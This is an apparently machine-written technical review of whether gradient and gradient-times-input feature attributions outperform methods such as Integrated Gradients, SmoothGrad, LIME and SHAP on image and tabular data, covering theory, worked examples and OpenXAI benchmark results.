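# Are gradient and gradient-times-input attributions consistently the strongest explanation methods on image and tabular data?

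## The claim, the methods and what "strongest" can mean

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine learning model by scoring how much each input feature mattered to the output. The features may be the pixels of an image or the columns of a table. For a model that predicts loan default, an attribution is a list with one number for income, one for age and so on. For an image classifier, the scores have the same layout as the image, so people usually view them as a heatmap, or saliency map. Developers use attributions to check, for instance, whether an X-ray model relies on a watermark in the corner of the film.

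Many methods produce such scores, and they often give different scores for the same prediction. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, sorts them into four families, which perturb the input, fit a simpler surrogate model, decompose the output, or use gradients. The gradient is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature. For a neural network, computing it takes one backward pass, the same kind of computation used in training, so gradient methods need little compute. Some comparisons also rank them at or near the top for quality.

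### The claim and its parts

The claim is that gradients and gradient times input (the gradient multiplied, feature by feature, by the input value) are consistently the strongest explanation methods on image and tabular data. No paper seems to make this whole claim, which is a generalisation from separate, narrower results.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) come closest to this claim in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They argue that simple local methods such as the gradient are often more reliable than the popular SHAP and Integrated Gradients for describing how a model behaves near one input. They ran experiments on tabular and image data but did not test gradient times input. The gradient's advantage appeared only on some tabular tasks, and on images every method they tried did about as well as guessing. They also warn that nobody can know in advance whether a method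 will work for a given task without strong additional knowledge of the data and the model.

The claim covers three methods (the plain gradient, the smoothed gradient and gradient times input) on two kinds of data, image and tabular. A method could do well on one kind and badly on the other, so each of the six combinations needs its own evidence.

"Consistently" means that the ranking has to hold across datasets, networks and metrics. On a fair reading, a method can occasionally lose by a narrow margin, but it cannot win on one network and finish near the bottom on the next, because a user choosing a method for a new model could not tell which result to expect. "Strongest" is relative to a set of competing methods and a criterion. A study that compares only gradient methods cannot show that any of them beats a method from another family.

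Gradient methods need a model whose output changes smoothly with its input, which further restricts the claim on tabular data. The output of a random forest changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Categorical columns, such as a patient's blood group, can't change by small amounts, so they have no gradient to compute. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026), which applies a form of gradient times input to clinical tables, treats the gradient as undefined for such columns and uses the network's attention weights for them instead. So on tabular data the claim can hold at most for numeric columns in neural networks and other smooth models.

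### Plain and smoothed gradients

Gradient attribution began with both domains in view. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed the gradient of the predicted class probability as an explanation of a single decision. In general form, for an output $f$ and an input $x$ with features $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\text{Gradient}_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

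The gradient's sign shows whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output, and its size shows by how much. Baehrens and colleagues tried this on a table of 150 iris flowers with four measurements each, and on images of handwritten digits. In the iris table, they examined what set *Iris setosa* and *Iris virginica* apart from *Iris versicolor*. The gradients pointed towards larger petals for *Iris setosa* and smaller ones for *Iris virginica*, a difference that a single importance score for the whole table would have hidden. Their iris classifier was a nearest-neighbour model with no usable gradient, so they fitted a smooth approximation of it and differentiated that. The scores therefore describe the original classifier only as well as the approximation matches it.

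In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) justified using the gradient to explain deep image networks by analogy with a linear model, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient's absolute value and, for colour images, kept the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel.

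Taking the absolute value discards the gradient's sign, and whether this helps depends on the data. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset in which an object may be lighter or darker than its background. On MNIST, which contains white handwritten digits on black, they regarded positive gradients as meaningful evidence for the class. "The gradient" in a ranking can therefore refer to either signed or absolute values, and a result for one may not hold for the other.

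Gradient maps of photographs look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative itself fluctuates at very small scales. They moved from one image to another that a person could not tell apart from it, and the partial derivatives at a single pixel changed sharply along the way, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

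$$\text{SmoothGrad}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

The noise $\varepsilon_k$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye. On their photographs, a $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 copies brought little visible change. The maps looked more coherent than those of the plain gradient, but this does not establish whether they describe the network better.

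### Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, described gradient times input as an improvement on gradient maps:

$$\text{GradientTimesInput}_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear model, the product is exactly how much the output would fall if $x_i$ were set to zero. For a nonlinear model, it is a first-order estimate of that fall, and it can be far off where the output has flattened out. Some papers also discard the signs here. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, for example, multiplies the absolute gradient by the absolute input.

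Multiplying the gradient by the input gives every zero-valued pixel a score of zero, whatever its gradient. As Smilkov and colleagues point out, if zero encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. The product also copies edges from the image into the map, so some of the map's sharpness may come from the image rather than the network.

Integrated Gradients replaces the single gradient at the input with an average along a path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of features, and move in a straight line to the actual input:

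$$\text{IntegratedGradients}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. For images they recommend a black baseline. Programs approximate the integral with a sum, and they found that 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5% of the integral. With a baseline of zero and only one step, taken at the input itself, the sum is gradient times input. Comparing the two methods therefore tests whether the extra steps along the path are worth the added computation.

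### The rivals

Expected Gradients, from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the training data. This avoids the arbitrary choice of a single baseline, such as an all-black image, which always gives black pixels zero attribution.

Occlusion, which goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers part of an image and records how the classifier's output changes. Applied to a single feature, it sets that feature to zero and measures the exact drop in output, $f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = 0]})$, which gradient times input estimates. This requires one run of the model per feature.

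*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which switches off random groups of features and fits a small linear model to the resulting outputs, giving more weight to altered inputs that stay close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. For images, the features are patches of similar pixels, which LIME greys out.

SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value measures how much the output changes when a feature joins a subset of the other features, and aggregates that change over all subsets (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*). The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so practical versions approximate the value.

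Grad-CAM works only on convolutional networks. It uses gradients to weight the network's internal feature maps, then adds them up. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes the result as a coarse attribution. Grad-CAM highlights a blurred region, whereas the plain gradient gives a score for each pixel.

Most image networks contain ReLUs, units that pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass by also setting negative gradient signals to zero at each ReLU. The resulting maps are sharp, but they are no longer derivatives of the model's output.

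Rankings often also include layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output backwards through the network layer by layer. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows that one common variant, ε-LRP, equals gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs. A study that ranks the two separately on such a network is therefore counting the same method twice.

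### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient and gradient times input can rank features differently even in a model with only two features. Suppose the output is f = 3a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 2, so that f = 2.3. The gradient is (3, 1), which ranks a first because an increase in a raises the output three times as much as an equal increase in b. Gradient times input is (0.3, 2), which ranks b first because b contributes 2 of the total 2.3.

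The gradient and gradient times input can give different attributions, and both are correct because they measure different things. The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. Gradient times input measures contribution, which is how much of the output is due to a feature having its actual value instead of a baseline value, here zero. Other methods also measure either sensitivity or contribution.

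| Method | Score of a | Score of b | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | a |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 1 | a |
| Gradient times input | 0.3 | 2 | b |
| Integrated Gradients or occlusion, baseline (0, 0) | 0.3 | 2 | b |
| Integrated Gradients or occlusion, baseline (0, 1.9) | 0.3 | 0.1 | a |

The last row shows how much a contribution depends on its baseline. Suppose a and b are table columns with averages of 0 and 1.9. Compared with an average row, this input is unusual mainly in a, and a comes first again. Gradient times input has no explicit baseline, but it implicitly uses zero. If an analyst centres the columns before training, so that zero means "average", gradient times input gives (0.3, 0.1) for the same row and the same predictions.

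A different weakness of the gradient is that it depends on each input's units. If we record a in thousandths, the model becomes f = 0.003a + b with a = 100. The gradient for a falls from 3 to 0.003, and b now ranks first, while the product stays at 0.3. This rarely matters for images, because pixels share one scale, but a table may hold years next to dollars. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, note the same difficulty for linear models, where columns with large values can obscure the others. Putting all columns on a common scale helps, though it can change what the inputs mean. Benchmark results on tables therefore depend partly on how the researchers prepared the columns.

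Ancona and colleagues draw the same distinction, calling sensitivity local attribution and contribution global attribution. Their example is a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradient is larger for the second, so new money should go there. But for someone who has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes more, 105,000 dollars against 10,000. (The paper misprints the 10,000 as 1,000, but its total of 115,000 is right.) Ancona and colleagues hold that people usually want contribution from an explanation. That is reasonable when the question is why the model gave a particular output, but a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs the sensitivity.

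The distinction also affects test results. In the example with a and b, methods that rank b first do better on a test that sets features to zero and measures the change in output, while methods that rank a first do better on a test that changes each feature by the same small amount. The gradient and gradient times input cannot both do best on the same test, so the claim that both are strongest needs more than one criterion.

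The word "sensitivity" has other uses in this literature. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for the axiom that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different predictions, that feature must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient can violate this axiom, although it measures sensitivity in the ordinary sense. Bilodeau and colleagues use the word for the true positive rate of a statistical test.

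### Criteria and kinds of test

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local faithfulness, meaning that the explanation must match the model's behaviour near the input. Most of the dispute about gradients concerns faithfulness, which researchers measure in several ways that may disagree.

Stability is the degree to which an attribution stays the same when the input changes slightly. SmoothGrad has an advantage here because averaging removes fluctuations. Stability alone is weak evidence that a method is good, since a method that gave every input the same scores would be perfectly stable but useless. Stability can also conflict with faithfulness, because a faithful attribution has to change when the model's behaviour changes between similar inputs.

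Localisation, which applies to images, measures the share of the attribution that falls inside a box or outline drawn around the object. This assumes that the network bases its prediction on the object. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf. The leaf may well have helped the network, but highlighting it would lower the method's localisation score.

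Complexity is how many features a reader has to take in. Ribeiro and colleagues measure it for a linear explanation by counting the non-zero weights. An explanation with a few high scores is easier to read than one with thousands of middling scores, whether or not it is correct.

Researchers use so many indirect measures because real data does not come with correct attributions. A photograph in a dataset may be labelled "gazelle", but the dataset does not record which pixels a particular network used to arrive at that label. Knowledge of the subject cannot supply this information either. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that a model may use only some of the informative features, or may rely on uninformative ones because it has overfitted. An attribution that looks wrong may therefore reflect a fault in the method or in the model. Sundararajan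 and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate errors of the method, errors of the model and artefacts caused by altering the data. Visual inspection does not solve the problem because, as Ancona and colleagues warn, people favour explanations that match their own expectations.

The answer is missing partly because "How much did this pixel matter?" is not an exact question, as the two rankings of a and b show. Anyone with access to a model can run it on as many altered inputs as they like, so an exact question about its behaviour has an exact answer. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would show whether a suitably smooth model responds to a small change in ten watermark pixels, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%.

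The evidence on the claim comes from several kinds of study:

- Theoretical work derives what a method can or cannot reveal about a whole class of models.
- Benchmarks with known answers use artificial data or planted evidence, so that researchers know which features ought to score highly.
- Randomisation tests replace a network's trained weights with random ones and check whether the attribution changes.
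- Removal tests delete or alter the highly scored features and measure how the trained model's output changes.
- Retraining tests do the same but train the model again on the altered data first, because a model may fail on a damaged image merely for never having seen one like it.
- Large ranking studies run many methods across many datasets, networks and metrics.
- Studies of use measure whether people do better at a task, such as spotting a model's mistakes, when they have the attribution in front of them.

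## What theory predicts about gradients and gradient times input

Mathematical results support some parts of the claim and count against others. Each result holds only under certain conditions, which a particular network or dataset may not meet.

### The sign and size of a feature's influence

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, argue that the gradient should be the method of choice when the features are continuous and the model is differentiable. They first require that, if a feature's score is positive, the predicted probability rises when the feature increases slightly and falls when it decreases slightly. The reverse should hold for a negative score. "Slightly" means within some distance of the input, which may be extremely small. The gradient always meets this requirement, because a function with a positive slope at a point is increasing there.

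No method can meet the requirement over a feature's whole range if the output rises in one part and falls in another. Potyka and colleagues give the example of an anomaly detector that flags values far from zero. As its single feature moves from −0.5 to 0, the predicted probability falls from about 0.56 to 0.50, then rises to about 0.73 as the feature reaches 1. A score at −0.5 has only one sign, so it cannot describe both the fall and the rise. If the output only rises or only falls as a feature increases, the gradient's sign holds over the whole range. Potyka and colleagues conclude that the gradient gives the strongest guarantee available. They also prove that no method meeting the local requirement can give a score with the opposite sign to the gradient.

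This guarantee rules out wrong signs, but a feature that affects the output can still get a score of zero. For example, the gradient of $x^3$ is zero at $x=0$, although the function is increasing there. The definition restricts only non-zero scores, so even a method that gave every feature a zero would satisfy it.

Potyka and colleagues add a requirement on size. For a small change $h$ in the input, the scores $s_i$ should predict the new output $C(x+h)$ with an error $e(h)$ that shrinks faster than the change itself:

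$$C(x+h) = C(x) + \sum_i h_i s_i + e(h), \qquad \frac{e(h)}{\lVert h\rVert} \to 0 \text{ as } h \to 0$$

Only the gradient satisfies this requirement. That uniqueness comes from the choice of requirement, since its formula is the textbook definition of a gradient. Potyka and colleagues acknowledge that the size of an influence could be formalised in other ways. For example, defining it as the drop in output after setting one feature to its baseline value gives occlusion instead.

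Their experiment has the same limitation. They fitted logistic regressions to three tables (banknotes, breast tumours and diabetes) and compared each method's scores with the model's weights. The gradient's rank correlation with the weights was 1.000 on every table. LIME's was at least 0.976, and SHAP's ranged from −0.07 to 0.27. In a logistic regression the gradient is the list of weights multiplied by a common factor, so its perfect correlation was guaranteed. SHAP measures contribution, which also depends on the values in the row. For example, a column with a large positive weight contributes negatively in a row where its value is below average. The low correlations therefore do not show that SHAP measured contribution badly.

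Gradient times input fails the requirement on signs whenever the input value is negative, because the product then has the opposite sign to the gradient. Standardised columns, which analysts shift and scale to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, contain many negative values. For a loan applicant with a below-average income, the gradient may be positive because more income would help, while the product is negative because the low income hurt. Both signs are reasonable, even though the product's does not meet the requirement.

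The support is also weaker for images than for tables. Potyka and colleagues restrict their recommendation to continuous data and regard pixels, which take whole-number values, as discrete. A network still has a gradient at any image where its output is differentiable, but the gradient's sign may hold only for changes smaller than one grey level, the smallest possible change to a stored pixel.

### Where gradient times input equals costlier methods

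In some networks, gradient times input gives exactly the same scores as more elaborate methods. One of these is DeepLIFT, which compares the activation of each unit with its activation at a baseline input. Ancona and colleagues showed that gradient times input, ε-LRP and the "Rescale" version of DeepLIFT all work backwards through the network in the same way. They multiply by the weights and by one factor at each nonlinear unit, and they differ only in that factor. For a unit that turns an input $z$ into an output $r(z)$, and whose input is $\bar z$ when the network receives the baseline, the factors are:

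| Method | Factor at each nonlinear unit |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $r'(z)$ |
| ε-LRP | $r(z)/z$ |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | $\big(r(z)-r(\bar z)\big)/(z-\bar z)$ |

For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio $r(z)/z$ are both 1 when $z$ is positive and both 0 when it is negative, so gradient times input and ε-LRP match in ReLU networks when the stabilising constant ε is negligible. DeepLIFT also matches them if the baseline is zero and the network has no biases (the constants a layer adds to its weighted sums). Every $\bar z$ is then zero, and the DeepLIFT factor reduces to $r(z)/z$.

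Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also gives the same scores as gradient times input under the same conditions. Scaling the input of a ReLU network without biases by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so the gradient is constant along the straight path from zero to the input. The average gradient along that path therefore equals the gradient at the input, and one backward pass gives scores that would otherwise take dozens of passes.

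These conditions are narrow, since most trained networks have biases. With other nonlinear units, gradient times input may not even agree with ε-LRP. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions with sigmoid and softplus units. The output of these units at $z=0$ is not zero, so $r(z)/z$ can become extremely large.

Methods that give equal scores also share the same faults, so their agreement doesn't show that the scores are good. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) expresses the equality between gradient times input and ε-LRP through a Taylor expansion, which writes a function as a sum of linear, curved and interaction terms. Both methods give each feature only its own linear term. For f = ab with a = b = 1, gradient times input gives each feature a score of 1, so the scores total 2 while the output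 is 1. The missing interaction term accounts for the difference.

### SmoothGrad as a local linear fit

SmoothGrad has a similar link to LIME. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a simplified version called C-LIME, which draws Gaussian noise around the input and fits an ordinary linear regression to the model's outputs. With unlimited samples, C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same score:

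$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(a_i, f(a)\big)}{\sigma^2}, \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(x, \sigma^2 I)$$

This is the usual formula for a regression slope, the covariance of feature and output divided by the variance of the feature. Stein's lemma equates this ratio with the average gradient under Gaussian noise. SmoothGrad therefore describes the best linear fit to the model over a region whose size is set by $\sigma$, which is a firmer justification for the method than its tidier heatmaps.

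The theorem requires continuous features, the same noise for both methods, and a regression without weighting or feature selection. Standard LIME weights its samples, may first select a few features, and by default bins numeric columns. On images, its features are patches switched on or off, which are not continuous either. The theorem therefore does not apply to standard LIME, and SmoothGrad and standard LIME can still rank differently in a benchmark.

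Agarwal and colleagues also prove that both methods are stable, with a bound that tightens as the noise grows and loosens as the model's gradients grow. The number of samples their bounds require grows logarithmically with the number of features for SmoothGrad, but faster than linearly for C-LIME. They tested small networks on one simulated table and on two real ones, covering company bankruptcies and online shopping, from which they removed the categorical columns. The two methods nearly agreed after about 100 samples, and SmoothGrad was more stable than C-LIME for the same number of samples. The experiments support SmoothGrad as an efficient way to compute this linear fit, but they don't show whether a linear fit is what a user needs.

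### Saturation

A model's output often stops responding once a feature is large enough, which researchers call saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path from the baseline of 0 to $x=2$. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1.

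SmoothGrad helps only if some noisy copies land on the slope, below $x=1$. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, $x=1$ is two standard deviations from the input, so about 2.3% of copies land below it and the expected score is about 0.02. With 50 copies, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that none land there and the score is exactly 0.

| Method | Score at x = 2 |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 |
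| Gradient times input or ε-LRP | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.5 | about 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or occlusion, baseline 0 | 1 |

DeepLIFT and gradient times input disagree here because the network has a bias. Without biases, multiplying a ReLU network's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so this kind of saturation cannot occur.

Saturation is a more serious problem for gradient times input than for the gradient. The gradient of 0 is correct as a measure of sensitivity, since no change smaller than 1 would affect the output. But the product of 0 is wrong as a measure of contribution, because setting the feature to zero would remove the whole output. Potyka and colleagues defend zero gradients on similar grounds. In a smooth model, the slope is also small at nearby points, and averaging over a longer path can suggest a steady trend where none exists.

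The example does not show how often saturation distorts feature rankings in trained networks. The ranking changes when units inside the network saturate for some features and not for others. A confident prediction alone is not enough to change it, because in a two-class model that turns a single score into a probability, a probability near 1 shrinks every gradient by the same factor.

### Noise in deep networks

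A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces. Its gradient is constant within a piece and jumps at the border, where a unit switches on or off. Adding layers can multiply the number of pieces. For example, two ReLUs can build a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1. Stacking ten such layers divides that range into 1,024 pieces with slopes alternating between 1,024 and −1,024, so two inputs a thousandth apart can have opposite gradients. In deep networks, the gradients at nearby inputs can become almost unrelated, a problem known as shattering.

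A gradient can be noisy even when the output is nearly smooth. The function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of the line $y = x$, but its slope swings between −9 and 11, so the plain gradient at a point gives almost no indication of the overall trend. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.1 averages the gradient over many ripples and returns a slope of almost exactly 1.

Whether the plain gradient is wrong here depends on the size of change the user cares about, since it correctly describes the effect of a change of 0.0001 but badly misdescribes the effect of a change of 0.1. Potyka and colleagues argue that if a model's output changes abruptly, a faithful explanation should change too. Their argument holds for sensitivity to tiny changes, but people rarely look at a heatmap to learn about changes too small to see.

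### Logits and the softmax

Most image classifiers first compute one unbounded score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out that this quantity can be any function of the input, so adding its gradient can make the logit gradients almost arbitrary.

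Suppose a two-class model with inputs a and b has logits 3a + b and 0. The gradient of the first logit is (3, 1), which ranks a above b. Adding 10b to both logits gives 3a + 11b and 10b. The model still makes the same predictions with the same confidence for every input, but the gradient of the first logit is now (3, 11), which ranks b above a. Gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients change in the same way if they are computed from the logit.

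The gradients of the probability and of the difference between two logits do not have this problem, so the argument applies only to gradients of individual logits. It proves only that such distortion is possible. Standard training rewards correct probabilities and does not directly constrain a term shared by the logits, but ordinary networks do not necessarily acquire a large one.

### Inputs equal to zero

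Gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of 0, which is one case of a wider problem with baselines. Ancona and colleagues note that a baseline has to be a possible input value. A method therefore cannot distinguish an absent feature from one that happens to have that value. In a table with standardised columns, an applicant with exactly average income gets a score of 0 for income, however heavily the model relies on it.

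Rescaling an image changes which pixel values always score zero, much as centring the columns does in tables. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a programmer rescales them to run from −1 to 1, adjusting the first layer so that every prediction stays the same. If $g$ is a pixel's gradient on the original scale, its gradient-times-input score changes from $xg$ to $(x-0.5)g$. Black pixels can now receive nonzero scores, while mid-grey pixels always get zero. Two studies of the same network could rank gradient times input differently for this reason alone.

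A score of zero for an average income can still be correct as a contribution, because that income doesn't set an applicant apart from the average applicant. Integrated Gradients and occlusion also give zero to a feature that equals its baseline, but the user can choose another baseline. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad can give a nonzero score to a feature at its average value.

### Why no method can win everywhere

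The gradient describes the saturating function exactly near $x=2$, and Integrated Gradients correctly accounts for the function's whole change from $x=0$, so a method that did both would have to give one feature two different scores.

Ancona and colleagues make this precise with a property called Sensitivity-n. A method has this property if, for every group of n features, the group's scores add up to the change in output when all n are set to zero. Occlusion has it for single features, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline has it for all features together. None of the five methods they analyse, including these two and gradient times input, has it for every group size unless the model is linear. One score per feature cannot show how features interact. On one handwritten digit, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but from about 20 pixels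 onwards, removing those ranked highest by Integrated Gradients changed it more.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove a broader "no free lunch" theorem in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* They treat an attribution as a simple model $g$, such as a linear one, that approximates the real model $f$ around an input. According to Zhang and colleagues, eight common methods fit this description, including the gradient, SmoothGrad and gradient times input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood of inputs they consider and in how they measure error. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model of the chosen kind can achieve over all inputs. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its worst error is at least $d$ in some other neighbourhood.

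To prove this, Han and colleagues find the input where the explanation has the largest error, then build a neighbourhood along the line that leads to it. For the saturating function on the range from 0 to 2, the best straight line has a maximum error of 0.25. The gradient at $x=2$ gives a flat line at 1, which is exact from $x=1$ to $x=2$ but off by 1 at $x=0$. A line through the same point with a slope of 0.5, the average slope that Integrated Gradients uses, is exact at both ends but off by 0.5 at $x=1$.

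The theorem rules out a method that is accurate in every neighbourhood, but one method can still be best for a neighbourhood the user has chosen. The neighbourhood in the proof may contain inputs that never occur in practice, so the theorem does not rule out one method being best on all the neighbourhoods that people care about.

### Impossibility results that favour the gradient

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a result about attribution methods that are complete and linear. These include Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the main alternatives to the gradient. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

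Suppose a user wants to tell from a feature's score whether the output rises or falls as that feature increases. The user has one rate of correct answers when the output rises and another when it falls. If each rate is measured on the worst-case model in a flexible class, the two add up to at most 1, a total that random guessing also reaches. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, and that the class can represent simple piecewise linear functions, as sufficiently large ReLU networks can.

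The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it further away. With one feature and a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives $f(x)-f(0)$. Two models with the same outputs at 0 and 2 therefore get the same score at $x=2$, even if one is rising there and the other is falling. The failure also occurs in models that aren't contrived. For a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues show that every complete and linear method gets the sign of the slope wrong in 25% to 50% of cases.

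They also prove that the gradient can always distinguish a model that barely responds to a feature from one that responds more strongly, if the change in the feature is small enough. Gradient times input can do the same if the user knows the input value and it is not zero, because dividing by that value recovers the gradient.

This supports the claim, but only for sensitivity. Integrated Gradients still gives the exact difference between the output and the baseline output, which the gradient cannot do. The theorem also considers the worst case over a whole class of models, whereas training produces particular ones. It doesn't specify how small a change must be for the gradient to be reliable. In the function with ripples, the change must be well under a thousandth.

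### How simple a model has to be

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, examine how much a gradient reveals about the rest of a model. They start from knowledge of the general class a model belongs to and its prediction for one input. They call an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of candidate models than the prediction alone does, and they measure complexity by how well the candidates can fit random labels.

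By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function with bounded outputs. Any such function can be changed in a tiny region around the input to have the required gradient, without changing its outputs at other data points. This does not contradict Bilodeau and colleagues, because the gradient may be correct over a region too small to contain any other data.

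Gradients become informative if the class limits both how steep its functions are and how fast their gradients change, but limiting steepness alone is not enough. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, a standard bound limits the error of a prediction based on it to $\beta r^2/2$ at distance $r$. For a linear model, $\beta$ is zero and the gradient describes the whole function. For the function with ripples, $\beta$ is 10,000, and the bound is already 0.5 at a distance of 0.01. Günther and colleagues also show that a gradient becomes informative if the developer limits the model's steepness and certifies that the gradient changes slowly within a stated distance of the input.

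SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, so the result does not show that gradients are worse than competing methods. It also does not measure how much information an explanation carries, so it cannot rank methods. Günther and colleagues leave open which values of $\beta$ are low enough for practical use. They cite work showing that accurate image classifiers can have low curvature, so the favourable conditions are achievable for images.

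Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, link the grainy look of gradient maps to these sharp changes. They prove that when neighbouring features are strongly correlated, as pixels are, a grainier gradient map goes with sharper transitions in the network's function. They then trained networks that differed only in how much the ReLU was smoothed. On Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and Imagenette (a subset of ImageNet), the maps became grainier on average as the smoothed ReLU approached the ordinary one.

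In their account, the grain reflects how the network works, and methods such as SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM remove it by describing a smoother substitute for the network. They call the resulting difference in graininess the "explanation gap". The plain gradient uses no substitute, so its gap is zero by definition. A small gap therefore does not show that a method finds the pixels that matter most. SmoothGrad may have a larger gap and still describe the network better over the larger changes that a user cares about. Training with smoother units avoids part of this trade-off by making the plain gradient less grainy without a substitute, but it does not help explain an existing ReLU network.

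## Benchmarks on tabular data

On tabular data, the gradient's rank depends largely on the benchmark's definition of a correct attribution. The gradient ranks first or nearly first when the correct attribution is a sensitivity, but gradient times input usually does much worse on the same tests. In a benchmark where the correct attribution is a contribution, gradient times input still does worse than SHAP.

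### OpenXAI with logistic regression

In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) tested the gradient, SmoothGrad and gradient times input alongside Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and a control that assigns random scores. They used one synthetic table and seven real ones about lending, income, crime and health, with 768 to 102,209 rows. For each table they trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the columns into a probability, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. Many of the results changed in a later revision of the paper, which averages over up to 1,000 test rows per table.

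One of the tables, HELOC, holds the credit records of 9,871 homeowners, and the models predict whether each will repay a line of credit within two years. For the logistic regression, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues took the model's coefficients as the true attribution. They then computed each method's rank correlation with the coefficients, which is 1 for an identical order and about 0 for a random one. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all scored 1.000, LIME scored 0.946, and gradient times input and SHAP both scored 0.291. The other tables gave a similar pattern:

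| Table | Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients | LIME | Gradient times input | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.895 | 0.868 |
| COMPAS (criminal records) | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.320 | 0.287 |
| HELOC | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| Framingham (heart disease) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.280 | 0.208 |
| German Credit | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.122 | −0.001 |
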